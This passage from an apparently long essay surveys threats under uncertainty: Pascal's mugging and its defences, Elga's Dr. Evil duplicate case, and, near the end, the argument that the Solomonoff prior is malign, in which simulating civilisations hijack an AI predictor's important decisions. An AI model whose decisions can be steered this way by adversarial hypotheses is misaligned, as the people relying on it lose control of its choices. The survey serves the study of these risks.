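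Forgetting a word from a list is much easier than forgetting a threat of torture, so none of this proves that a frightened person could stop thinking about the basilisk. Wang and colleagues count stress as a form of mental load, so her attempts to suppress the thought may backfire immediately. Pressure from other people may also make suppression harder. *Taming the white bear*, a 2023 study, found that people suppress a thought more successfully when they feel less pressure not to think it. If that also holds outside the laboratory, furiously ordering people in capital letters not to think about superintelligences is a poor way to stop them from doing so.

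The method a person uses to suppress a thought also affects how much effort it takes and how well it works. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* notes that Wegner's instruction left participants to choose between blocking all thoughts, thinking of something else such as a pink elephant, repeating a tune and letting their minds wander. Raemon's suggestion of finding another interesting subject is closest to thinking of a pink elephant. It gives the person something to do other than check whether the frightening thought has gone.

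## Pascal's mugging and threats of unlimited size

When Alice threatened to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he paid her $1,000, he had reason to pay only if he thought she was more than 10% likely to press the button. If he had $10 million to lose, any chance above 0.01% would have been enough. A threatener who can name a harm of any size might therefore seem able to make any threat work, however unlikely they are to carry it out.

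*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The next step, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still. Most people would laugh at the stranger, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that really did multiply probabilities by utilities, which a philosopher might try to mug as a joke.

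Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times what is in it. Pascal refuses, so the mugger says that he has magical powers and can grant any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet as much as one happy day, or 1 util, and he values days in proportion to their number. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, which gives the offer an expected value of 100 utils. Pascal hands over the wallet for an expected gain of 99 utils.

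The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In Bostrom's version, Pascal has doubts about infinity, but the mugger says his own powers are finite.

### Why the larger claim wins

Let N be the stake that the mugger names, p(N) the agent's credence that paying will secure it, and c the cost of paying. The agent pays if

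p(N) · N > c

If each thousandfold increase in N lowers the credence only tenfold, the product grows a hundredfold each time, and the mugger can keep raising N until the product outweighs any loss from complying. If the credence falls in inverse proportion to N, he gains nothing by exaggerating, and if it falls faster, exaggerating weakens his threat.

The philosopher Peter Baumann (not the Baumann who devised Alice's button) replied to Bostrom that Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver should shrink as the promise grows. That is reasonable for money, and Pascal doubts that the mugger owns 20,000 livres. But as *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out, the mugger relies on the same magic whatever he promises, so if he can conjure up 10¹⁸ happy days, he can presumably conjure up 10²⁴.

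Yudkowsky gives a more general reason. A common way to make Occam's razor precise is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that describes it, so twenty extra digits make it about a million times less likely. But some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), the mugger offers to save lives instead of threatening them. If he offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), about 332 binary digits are enough to offset the size of the offer, and a full description of his powers might well be that long. If he offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the description would have to be more than a googol digits long to offset it, and it is plainly shorter than that.

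For the same reason, Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to show the real problem. He would give a random person less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of having such powers, so he could turn down Bostrom's offer, but not a sufficiently larger one. The problem also arises without a mugger, because if stakes grow faster than probabilities shrink, an expected utility summed over every hypothesis the agent entertains does not converge.

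Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, adds a gang that preys on people like Pascal. Its members ask each victim how likely he thinks it is that they are honest, then offer just enough to make the deal attractive. If a victim says one in a trillion, they offer him 1.5 trillion happy days. His caution affects only the size of the promise, and a larger promise is no harder for them to make.

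### A mugger who never appears

A real mugger gives the victim some evidence for the threat, however weak, and says what to do. An agent that only imagines a mugger has to invent both the threat and the demand, so almost any act could be the one that matters. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post remarked that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably lead whoever runs our world as a simulation to cause vast suffering. *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* argues that an agent whose credence falls too slowly as N grows should already be giving money to strangers in case they are planning a threat.

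Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* moves from a real mugger to an imagined one. In a pub, a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret group is preparing a deadly plague. The brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and it can finish the vaccine needed only if somebody buys one more pint. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance and the rest of the story one in a million, so the whole story has a one in a quadrillion chance of being true. But ten quadrillion people might live in the future if humanity survives. Pascal buys the pint because doing so saves ten lives on average, or a tenth of a life if there is a 99% chance that humanity will die out early anyway.

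The stranger then warns him that he will face the same choice for the rest of his life, even when nobody presents it to him. If he drives to the shop near an embassy, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Every errand has some tiny chance of ending humanity, and an expected-utility maximiser has to choose the errand with the smallest chance.

A policy of refusing threats won't help with the errands, because there is nobody to deter. It is also less useful against a mugger than it was against Alice. Bob did better by refusing if threateners who target only likely payers were more than nine times as common as those who punish everybody. The nine is the harm divided by the demand, minus one. If the harm is a trillion times the demand, the selective threateners must be about a trillion times as common as the others for refusing to be better.

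### Four defences and one offer

The usual defences change either the value of the stake or the probability. The table applies a simple version of each to Bostrom's mugger, first with his original offer and then with that offer multiplied by a million. Pascal should keep his wallet if the expected benefit of paying is below 1 util.

| Pascal's rule | Benefit if offered 10¹⁸ days | Benefit if offered 10²⁴ days |
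|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 million |
| Nothing is worth more than a billion utils | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Divide the credence by the number of days | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| An opposite hypothesis cancels 99.9% of the benefit | 0.1 | 100,000 |

### Putting a limit on utility

If the best and worst outcomes are at most B utils apart, a claim with credence p can add at most p times B to the expected utility of acting on it. A mugger who knows this will stop inflating his offer and will either ask for less money or look for a more believable story. This Pascal would still give up a ten-millionth of his wallet. If the mugger raised Pascal's credence to one in 100 million, paying would be worth 10 utils and he would get the whole wallet. Like an ordinary swindler, though, he would need evidence to raise it that far.

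Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a drawback of this protection. Suppose that the utility of ten billion years of happy life is very close to the upper limit. One gamble on a fair coin gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads, and an hour and one second of misery for tails. An agent with bounded utility may choose the first, giving up the chance of a vastly longer life to avoid the risk of one more second of misery.

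Threats make the problem harder, because resisting them requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is one, since another year of suffering seems no less bad when many years of suffering came before it. Near such a limit, an agent would accept a huge increase in the suffering at stake in exchange for a tiny reduction in its probability.

Agents with bounded utility can also become preoccupied with unlikely hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that earlier generations hid a horrible past. If the past was good, the world's total value is already near the upper limit, and further benefits add almost nothing. The utopians may therefore prefer a benefit to a few people if the conspiracy theory is true over a benefit to everybody if it is false. A swindler could exploit this by offering benefits that they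 would receive only if the conspiracy theory is true.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Bradley Monton defends the proposal that people should ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He calls it Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. According to *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022), Monton argues that maximising expected value is a good policy in the long run, but people live only once and not for long. The argument is strong in Pascal's case, because if Pascal accepted one such offer every second, he would wait about 317 million years, on average, for one to be honoured.

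Wilkinson accepts that this may be a good reason for someone thinking only about their own life. He finds it less convincing in ethics, where countless people make separate choices and some of their long shots will eventually succeed.

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the magician gets nothing, whatever he promises. But the rule doesn't protect against a claim just above the threshold. If the stranger in the pub could make his story of plague and beer plausible enough to deserve a probability of 1 in 50,000, the pint would be worth 200 billion lives on average. A mugger who knows the threshold should therefore avoid magic and use the largest stake that a fairly believable story can support.

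The rule also gives different results depending on how the possibilities are divided. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a burglary next year is made up of many smaller chances of a burglary in a particular minute, and someone who ignored each of those would leave the door unlocked. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring the most extreme outcomes at each end of the range, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. But then creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one such life with a probability just above it.

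### Doubting claims of great influence

Robin Hanson's defence concerns what the agent should believe. If one person's decision determines the fate of N people, very few of those people can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, an agent should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1 in N to being the one who decides. This probability falls as fast as the stake rises, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

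This penalty isn't enough by itself. If the credence is exactly 1 in N, paying $5 saves one life on average, which is a bargain. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the victim haggles the mugger down to a penny for a five-hundredth of the lives, and the penny still saves one life on average. Yudkowsky therefore combines Hanson's penalty with the usual complexity penalty, which makes the expected benefit tiny and should let the sums converge.

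A mugger might try to get round the rule by threatening one person with N years of pain instead of threatening N people. The natural reply is to count years or moments of life instead of people, as the table does with Pascal's happy days.

The penalty has the strange effect of making the agent reject some claims despite strong evidence. Suppose the mugger tears open the sky and shows the victim a fiery portal. The victim would need more evidence than any human brain could take in to overcome odds of a googolplex to one, so he still believes that the mugger is lying about the lives. Later a colleague brings him equations that explain dark energy perfectly. He rejects them because they imply that humanity could one day create a googolplex people, which would give people alive now too much influence.

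Yudkowsky found a partial solution. If the portal is a billion times more likely to appear when the mugger is honest, the victim's credence rises from 1 in N to a billion in N. Paying then saves a billion lives in expectation, whatever N is. The victim's decision therefore depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the claim, which seems right. Yudkowsky still found it odd to hand over the money while believing that the mugger is almost certainly lying, and called the problem "wide-open".

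The man in the pub can accept Hanson's penalty and still buy the beer, because his stakes are ordinary by these standards. Yudkowsky argues that everyday experience is ample evidence that we are among the few people who live early enough to affect a huge future. Suppose that ten billion people each make 10,000 purchases, and that one of these purchases decides whether humanity survives. The chance that a particular pint is the decisive purchase is 1 in 10¹⁴, which is ten times the credence Pascal started with.

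### Cancelling opposite hypotheses

The usual answer to Pascal's original wager is that for every god who rewards belief there may be another who punishes it. Similarly, the mugger might kill all those people if he does get his five dollars. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out.

However, they have to cancel almost perfectly. In the table, Pascal thinks the mugger is 99.9% as likely to take away the promised days as to grant them. He therefore keeps his wallet when he hears the original offer, but not when he hears the larger one. The mugger only needs a slight reason to favour his version, and can then raise the stake. His own word may be enough, since people tell the truth more often than chance would predict. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post replied that this isn't true of people with such an obvious motive to lie. But that only makes the mugger's word weak evidence,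 or perhaps evidence for the opposite, and in either case the two possibilities no longer cancel.

Cancelling looks more promising when the mugger exists only in the agent's imagination, since no testimony makes one threat more probable than its opposite. Balfour's Pascal tries it by suggesting that a politician who uses the shop near the embassy might be less likely to start a war, because its packaging is a calming blue and the other shop's is bright orange. The stranger rightly points out that two absurd stories needn't be equally probable. But nobody could estimate the difference, so an agent that acts on its best guess will be acting mostly on noise.

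### Allowing for one's own mistakes

Russell considers whether Pascal could protect himself by planning for errors in his own estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal can't tell which is which and guesses at random. The gang always offers 1.5 utils divided by his estimate. If he guesses the higher figure, the offer is really worth about 0.75 utils. If he guesses the lower one, the gang promises far more, and the offer is worth about 7,500 utils. He should therefore plan to refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest.

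Russell's more realistic model, in which Pascal's guesses are partly informative, has the same peculiarity, though it helps with some offers. If Pascal estimates a chance of one in a trillion, he should divide the expected benefit by about 225, so he can resist an offer that seems to return a hundred times his stake. He should still accept one that seems to return a thousand times his stake, and the gang can easily promise that.

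### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty also arises outside expected utility theory. In their example, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life as you lie on your deathbed. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. You accept, and he offers a hundred years, with the chance multiplied by 0.999 again. Each swap looks excellent. After 50,000 of them, you hold a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

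Every theory has at least one of three flaws. A "timid" theory rejects at least one swap that multiplies the prize enormously for a tiny extra risk. A "reckless" theory ranks the last ticket above the first. The third kind ranks every ticket above the one before it, but doesn't rank the last above the first. Theories that bound utility or ignore small probabilities are timid.

Recklessness causes problems for an agent even when nobody is trying to cheat it. Given some weak assumptions, Beckstead and Thomas prove that a reckless agent will prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward it is certain to get, as in Pascal's original wager. They also construct a gamble that such an agent prefers to every prize the gamble offers, so whatever the agent won, it would want to swap the prize for another try.

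Wilkinson nevertheless defends what he calls fanaticism, which is nearly the same as recklessness. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to save one life for certain or to fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept something worse, such as letting the ranking of two charities depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. This argument doesn't assume that expected value is the right guide. He also distrusts intuitions about small risks, noting that people in one experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

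That is a serious case for taking long shots but a weaker one for paying muggers, because nobody in Wilkinson's example chose the number of lives to suit the donor's credence. A donor could accept his conclusion and still think that a stranger's bare assertion deserves a credence that falls as fast as the promise grows.

### What a mugger can still take

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* separates a flaw in how the agent forms beliefs from the question of what to do about unlikely but enormous payoffs. A starting probability that falls in proportion to the stake deals with the flaw and limits the agent's losses, but it doesn't answer the question.

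Limiting utility and doubting claims of influence both stop the mugger from controlling the agent's choice, because beyond some point promising a larger number gets him nothing more. He can still extract a little from each claim, and more if he has evidence. Ignoring small probabilities completely stops muggers who claim magical powers, but leaves the agent exposed to anyone with a plausible enough story. If the agent allows for its own mistakes, the mugger has to promise more, which he can easily do. Cancelling opposite hypotheses against each other doesn't limit the loss once he can make one outweigh the other.

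When the mugger is imaginary, the agent's main loss may be the time it spends comparing one remote catastrophe with another. A limit on utility makes these comparisons matter less, but the agent still has to make them. A probability threshold removes that need if the agent can tell roughly which possibilities fall below it without examining each one. For Balfour's Pascal, who only wants to buy groceries, the time saved may justify the odd behaviour near the threshold.

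## Threats to simulated copies

In *Pascal's Mugging*, the stranger threatens people who live in a simulation somewhere else. The threat is more frightening if the victim might be one of those simulated people. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes a villain in this position.

Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a moon base that nobody can attack. The Philosophy Defense Force (PDF), which never misleads anyone, sends him a letter saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base in its laboratory. Dup has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the same letter. If Dup goes through the motions of surrendering within ten minutes, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

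The PDF can't harm Dr. Evil, but the man reading the letter can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup. Before it arrived, he might have planned to ignore any such message because he was certain who he was and didn't care about duplicates. Elga argues that after reading it, he should consider himself equally likely to be Dr. Evil or Dup, and should surrender.

### The decision

Let V be what Dr. Evil loses by giving up his plan, T how much worse torture is than good treatment, and d the reader's probability of being Dup. If he is Dup, surrendering saves him from torture and costs him nothing, because Dup has no bomb. Surrendering is therefore better if

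d · T > (1 − d) · V

If d is one half, he should surrender when T exceeds V, that is, when torture is worse for him than losing the plan. If torture is 20 times as bad, he should surrender whenever d is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a fairly small doubt about who he is can be enough.

### The indifference principle

Elga bases the figure of one half on a principle about self-locating belief. A possible world is a complete way things might be, and a "centered world" is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it. Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart. His principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence (degree of belief).

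He argues for it with three cases about a man called Al:

- **Duplication.** Researchers copy Al while he sleeps. The next morning Al and the duplicate wake up with indistinguishable experiences.
- **Toss and duplication.** The researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands, so the coin should not affect Al's opinion about who he is.
- **Coma.** The researchers toss the coin and make the duplicate, but let only one of the two wake up. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails.

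Elga claims that whoever wakes in the coma case should still assign heads a probability of 10%, because he has learned nothing about the coin. His evidence is the same as if he had woken in the toss case and someone had told him, "either it was heads and you are Al, or it was tails and you are the duplicate". So being told this in the toss case should also leave his probability for heads at 10%.

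If Al learned that he was Al, the probability of heads would also stay at 10%, so "tails and Al" must be nine times as likely as "heads and Al". It follows from the coma case that "tails and duplicate" is also nine times as likely as "heads and Al". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, so each has half of the 90% probability of tails, or 45%. "Heads and Al" has a ninth of that, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate".

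| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 5% | 5% |
| **Tails** | 45% | 45% |

Elga rejects the objection that Al should trust his memories of being Al, and so be confident of heads in the coma case. The duplicate has the same apparent memories, so if the objection were right, whoever woke up would be confident of heads, and he would be wrong nine times in ten.

### Reported copies and imagined ones

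The principle applies only to people in the same possible world. Elga rejects as absurd the broader claim that all indistinguishable situations deserve equal credence, because it would make you as likely to be a brain in a vat as a person with a body. So Dr. Evil doesn't have a 50% chance of being a copy just because somebody could have copied him.

Suppose that no letter arrives, but Dr. Evil thinks there is one chance in a million that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders. The principle then gives him one chance in two million of being the duplicate, so he should surrender only if torture is about two million times as bad as losing his plan. He would also have to guess what the captor wants, since a different captor might torture a duplicate that did surrender.

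A credible letter changes the answer because it makes it much more likely that a duplicate exists. Even if Dr. Evil doubted the PDF's honesty and thought its story only 20% likely to be true, he would have a 10% chance of being Dup. If torture is 20 times as bad as losing the plan, he should surrender.

This protection against imagined captors depends on how much credence a world with many copies deserves. According to a rule called self-indication, your existence favours worlds in proportion to how many people they contain who could be you. Suppose Dr. Evil starts with one chance in a million that a simulator has made a billion copies of him. Self-indication multiplies the odds by about a billion, so he ends up 99.9% sure that he is a copy, although he has no evidence of any simulator. A large enough number of copies can then outweigh the low initial probability of the simulator, just as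 a large enough number of victims can outweigh the low probability of the mugger's threat.

Elga's views push him towards this rule. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he accepted that he was committed to favouring worlds with many observers like himself, but said he didn't like it. A rival rule, self-sampling, in its simplest form doesn't make a world more probable for containing more copies, so Dr. Evil's chance of being a copy stays below one in a million. But Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, show that self-sampling can make someone disagree with the known odds of an untossed fair coin if the toss will decide how many copies there are. Rejecting self-indication still seems the less bad option for an agent that wants to ignore captors it has merely imagined, though a formal prior might give them weight in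 another way.

### The brain race

Elga is "not entirely comfortable" with telling Dr. Evil to surrender, because Dr. Evil could have prepared for the letter. He could have filled his base with brains in vats whose experiences matched his own, and arranged for each to be tortured if it surrendered. With 200 such brains, the reader of the letter would have a 99% chance of being one of them and should refuse to surrender. But the Philosophy Defense Force could have made thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could have responded by installing millions of brains.

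Elga argues that Dr. Evil could be one of the brains even though he remembers building them. Anyone who has this memory should trust it as a record of what Dr. Evil did, but not as proof that he is Dr. Evil. This is convincing if one accepts the principle, since the brains have the memory too. The principle also means that whoever can afford more copies wins, whatever their cause.

### Is one half the right number?

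The most vulnerable step is the claim about the coma case. Suppose Al would wake in the toss case already 90% sure that he was the original. In the coma case, being the original means that the coin landed heads, so he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. If a is his initial credence that he is Al, his credence in heads after waking in the coma case should be

0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

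Critics call the argument circular because the coin's probability stays at 10% only if Al already gives the two identities equal credence.

The argument isn't circular for someone who finds the 10% obvious before thinking about who Al is, but it won't persuade anyone who starts with a different value of a. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) likewise notes that the laws of probability don't imply the principle, so anyone defending it has to rely on assumptions that seem plausible. Equal credence may still be a sensible default for a man who has no reason to favour either answer.

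Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, denies that someone who can't tell which of two people he is must give each possibility a probability of exactly 50%. He distinguishes risk, where there is good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, where there isn't. A spin of a roulette wheel is risky, but the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain. Weatherson thinks Elga treats ignorance about who one is as if it were a fair spin of the wheel. The person could instead treat both possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%.

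On this view, Al should also be uncertain about the coin in the coma case. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 20% to 80%, his credence in heads ranges from about 3% to 31%. Weatherson compares him to Jane, who knows nothing about the six horses in a race but knows that her neighbour Mack chose his by rolling a fair die. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the number on the die matches the winning horse. Weatherson thinks she should become uncertain about the die. But one could equally say that what she knows about dice should settle her opinion about the horses, so the example doesn't show which opinion should change.

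In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes objects that ranges are arbitrary too, since there is no more reason to choose 0.317 to 0.753 than 0.292 to 0.819. The least arbitrary range is 0 to 1, but it gives Dr. Evil no guidance, because surrendering is better at one end and refusing is better at the other. If torture is 20 times as bad as losing the plan, surrendering is better whenever the probability of being a copy is above 4.8%. Dr. Evil should then surrender even if Weatherson's doubts about precision lead him to replace a single probability with a range of 20% to 80%.

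Weatherson also points out that with infinitely many duplicates, equal credences would all have to be zero, although one is certain to be somebody. Builes is willing to accept this result, but says that one can instead restrict the principle to finite cases, and the PDF has made only one duplicate. Another of Weatherson's objections could matter more. Some philosophers think that a person's evidence depends on his surroundings, so the real Dr. Evil's evidence might include the fact that he is on the moon. Builes replies that the principle covers only possibilities compatible with one's evidence, however one defines it. This answers the objection, but it could also let the real Dr. Evil ignore the letter. Dup would feel just as sure of being on the moon, so he would ignore it too and suffer as a result.

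Builes supports equal credence by noting that anything else forces identical people to disagree. If each reader thinks he is probably the safe one, each also thinks the other will probably be tortured, though they have the same information and reason in the same way.

### Whose fate counts?

Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that rationality requires no particular credence about whether one is Dr. Evil or Dup. How a die is rolled can explain why each face is equally likely, but no process assigns an observer to be Dr. Evil or Dup. The two readers must choose alike because their experiences are identical. Their "probabilities" therefore express only how much they care about each copy's fate. A reader who cares only about Dr. Evil can give Dup no weight and refuse, and Adlam would not call him irrational. In her view, the disagreement that troubles Builes is harmless because neither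 reader is mistaken.

Her view clarifies whether Dr. Evil's doubt is a weakness. If only the results on the moon count, he would do better never to suspect that he was Dup, because the doubt makes him give up his plan. If Dup's results count equally, the doubt loses the value of the plan (V) once and prevents the harm of torture (T) once, so he does better to have it whenever T is greater than V.

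Adlam can't tell a frightened reader how worried to be about what will happen to him. Elga finds this hard to accept. In the interview, he imagines stepping out of a teleporter onto one of two kinds of ship that look alike inside. The door leads to a pizza party on one kind and opens into space on the other. He thinks there must be some answer to whether opening the door is reasonable.

Dogramaci and colleagues examine another alternative, a rule that gives a deceived person only a fraction of the probability of an undeceived person in the same world. If the fraction is a tenth, the reader has a 1 in 11 chance of being Dup. He should still surrender if torture is 20 times as bad as surrendering, and at that ratio he should refuse only if the fraction is below a twentieth.

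The rule also has the odd effect that someone in a room that might have trick lighting could become more confident that the lighting was normal just by opening her eyes, even if she knew beforehand exactly what she would see. Nobody has a good definition of "deceived" that avoids assuming what people should believe. Elga still leans towards equal credence, but says he is "a lot less confident" than he used to be.

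### If Dr. Evil never surrenders

In the case so far, the duplicate already exists when Dr. Evil makes his choice. If the PDF knew beforehand that he would never surrender, it would gain nothing by making and threatening a duplicate. A reputation for refusing can therefore protect him, as it does against ordinary blackmail, but only if the PDF learns of it before making the duplicate. Otherwise, the PDF must torture the duplicate to keep its word, even though this won't save the Earth.

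Predicting how someone would respond to a threat can also create the threat's victim. The surest way to find out what Dr. Evil would do might be to duplicate him and show the duplicate, Dup, the letter. Schwarz replied to a similar suggestion about blackmail by saying he was sure he was real, but that reply doesn't help here because Dup is also real.

A CDT agent who has read the letter takes Dup's existence as settled and applies the inequality above. If it gives equal credence to being the original and being Dup, it surrenders when torture is worse than losing the plan. Before any letter arrived, a CDT agent that didn't care about duplicates would bind itself to refuse, if the PDF would find out before making a duplicate. If the PDF made the duplicate anyway, the agent and its duplicate would both be bound to refuse, and both would regret it.

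An FDT agent treats the decisions on the moon and in the laboratory as a single decision, so if it surrenders in one place, it surrenders in both. If it cares about the plan even when it might be Dup, surrendering therefore means losing the plan for certain, rather than half the time. If Dup already exists and no forecast is involved, the agent surrenders only if torture is more than twice as bad as losing the plan.

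The same output also determines what an accurate PDF would have predicted. Suppose the PDF makes a duplicate only if it expects Dr. Evil to surrender, but has a probability e of wrongly expecting this when he would refuse. Let V be how bad surrendering is for him, and T how bad torture is. If he minds Dup's torture as much as his own, a policy of surrendering loses him V and a policy of refusing loses him e · T on average. Refusing is better if e is below V/T, which is 5% if torture is 20 times as bad as surrendering. In that case, an FDT agent that judges its policy this way refuses even after the letter has arrived, although it may be the duplicate in the laboratory. If it cares only about the man on the moon, it refuses however often the PDF makes mistakes.

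## Imagined simulators inside a universal prior

Dr. Evil has reason to think he may be a copy because he has read in a credible letter that one exists. Without a letter, an agent must rely on how probable it already considered simulators. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general rule for setting starting probabilities, now known as the universal prior. Some researchers believe that an agent following this rule could base its most important decisions on simulators it had only imagined.

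### Weighing programs by length

Under the universal prior, each hypothesis is a program for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program prints a sequence of observations, written as 0s and 1s, and a program *l* bits long has weight 2⁻ˡ. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives this weighting from the assumption that a randomly chosen program generates our world. If a coin toss decides each bit, a particular 50-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. A program 10 bits shorter gets 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight.

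In Solomonoff induction, the agent predicts the next observation by discarding every program that fails to reproduce what it has seen so far and comparing the weights of the rest. Suppose it has seen 0101 and only two programs are left, one of 20 bits that continues with 0 and one of 23 bits that continues with 1. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the agent gives 0 a probability of 8/9. In reality infinitely many programs are left, but the long ones have very little weight.

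The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so different universal machines give different priors and predictions, as Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Switching machines changes a program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages, but that number may be large.

The main theorem in favour of the method limits how badly it can do. Measure a predictor's loss on each observation as −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, so that a probability of one half costs 1 bit. If a rival predictor has weight *w* in the mixture, the mixture gives every sequence at least *w* times the probability that the rival gives it. Taking logarithms, Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, obtains

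loss of mixture − loss of rival ≤ −log₂ *w*

If *w* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the mixture never loses more than 1,000 bits more than the rival, however long the sequence.

However, nobody can carry out the calculation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any such predictor, a program can generate a sequence that the predictor never learns by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A program can approximate the universal prior from below, but in general we can't tell how close the approximation is. According to Sterkenburg, a more general version of Putnam's argument shows that this approach doesn't avoid the problem either.

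### Short programs with inhabitants

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that some of the programs with the most weight would contain agents trying to manipulate the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with the example of predicting what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and the room, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The third may be the shortest, because the universe may have started out simpler than the Earth is now and the prior does not penalize long running times. But the program must also specify where in the universe to find the typing, which could take many bits.

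A fourth program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours. To show how an indirect program like this could be shorter than a direct one, Xu invents python^10, a programming language in which programmers have to repeat each letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any long program in it is to use a single command, exec, that runs ordinary Python. Similarly, simulating a simpler universe might be a shorter way to describe ours.

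The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some very short programs describe worlds with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
2. Some inhabitants discover how simple their laws are, and conclude that their world has substantial weight in the universal prior.
3. They work out which events in their world a short program would be likely to read off as its output, and take control of those events.
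4. They simulate other worlds to find agents that use the prior for important decisions, and output exactly what such an agent observes.
5. When a decision they care about arrives, they change the output to steer it.

Xu estimates that the first of these takes few bits. He allows 6 bytes for the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to their neighbours, 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 bytes for saying which cell to read and when. That makes 16 bytes, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. By contrast, he thinks describing the situation of an agent using the prior for an important decision would take about a million bytes. Programmers have written the Game of Life in 6 bytes, but the figure for the starting pattern is a guess. The range is also wider than it looks, because a 10-byte program has 2⁷⁹²⁰ times the weight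 of a 1,000-byte one.

The inhabitants can gain more weight by choosing what to predict. They can skip worlds where nobody uses the prior, or where people use a version that gives the inhabitants' own world little weight. Xu guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on important decisions in those worlds would multiply the inhabitants' weight there by a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits.

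A program that predicts honestly and then cheats isn't necessarily longer than one that is always honest. Its text doesn't have to mention cheating, because the inhabitants think of it themselves. Rival groups of simulators also don't necessarily cancel each other out. One simple world may outweigh all the others, or groups from a hundred equally matched worlds could each try to interfere with a probability of 1%.

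Step 3 is harder to defend. The rule that turns events into output lies outside the simulated world and leaves no trace inside it. Suppose a machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might write 0, write 1 or do nothing. That allows 3⁸⁰ combinations, and the inhabitants could not find out by experiment which one applies. Xu answers that the inhabitants can use many likely channels at once, and that their method only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well. An honest program that reads off one person's typing also needs an unusual output rule. With this answer the argument could work, but neither side has calculated which output rules have more weight.

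### A world and its simulated twin

Wei Dai compares the two kinds of program term by term in a reply quoted in Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Dai imagines two universes, Predictoria and Adversaria, with the same deterministic laws but different starting conditions. An agent in Predictoria uses the universal prior. A civilisation in Adversaria has colonised its own universe and can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. Each simulation is a full-scale physical replica with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events.

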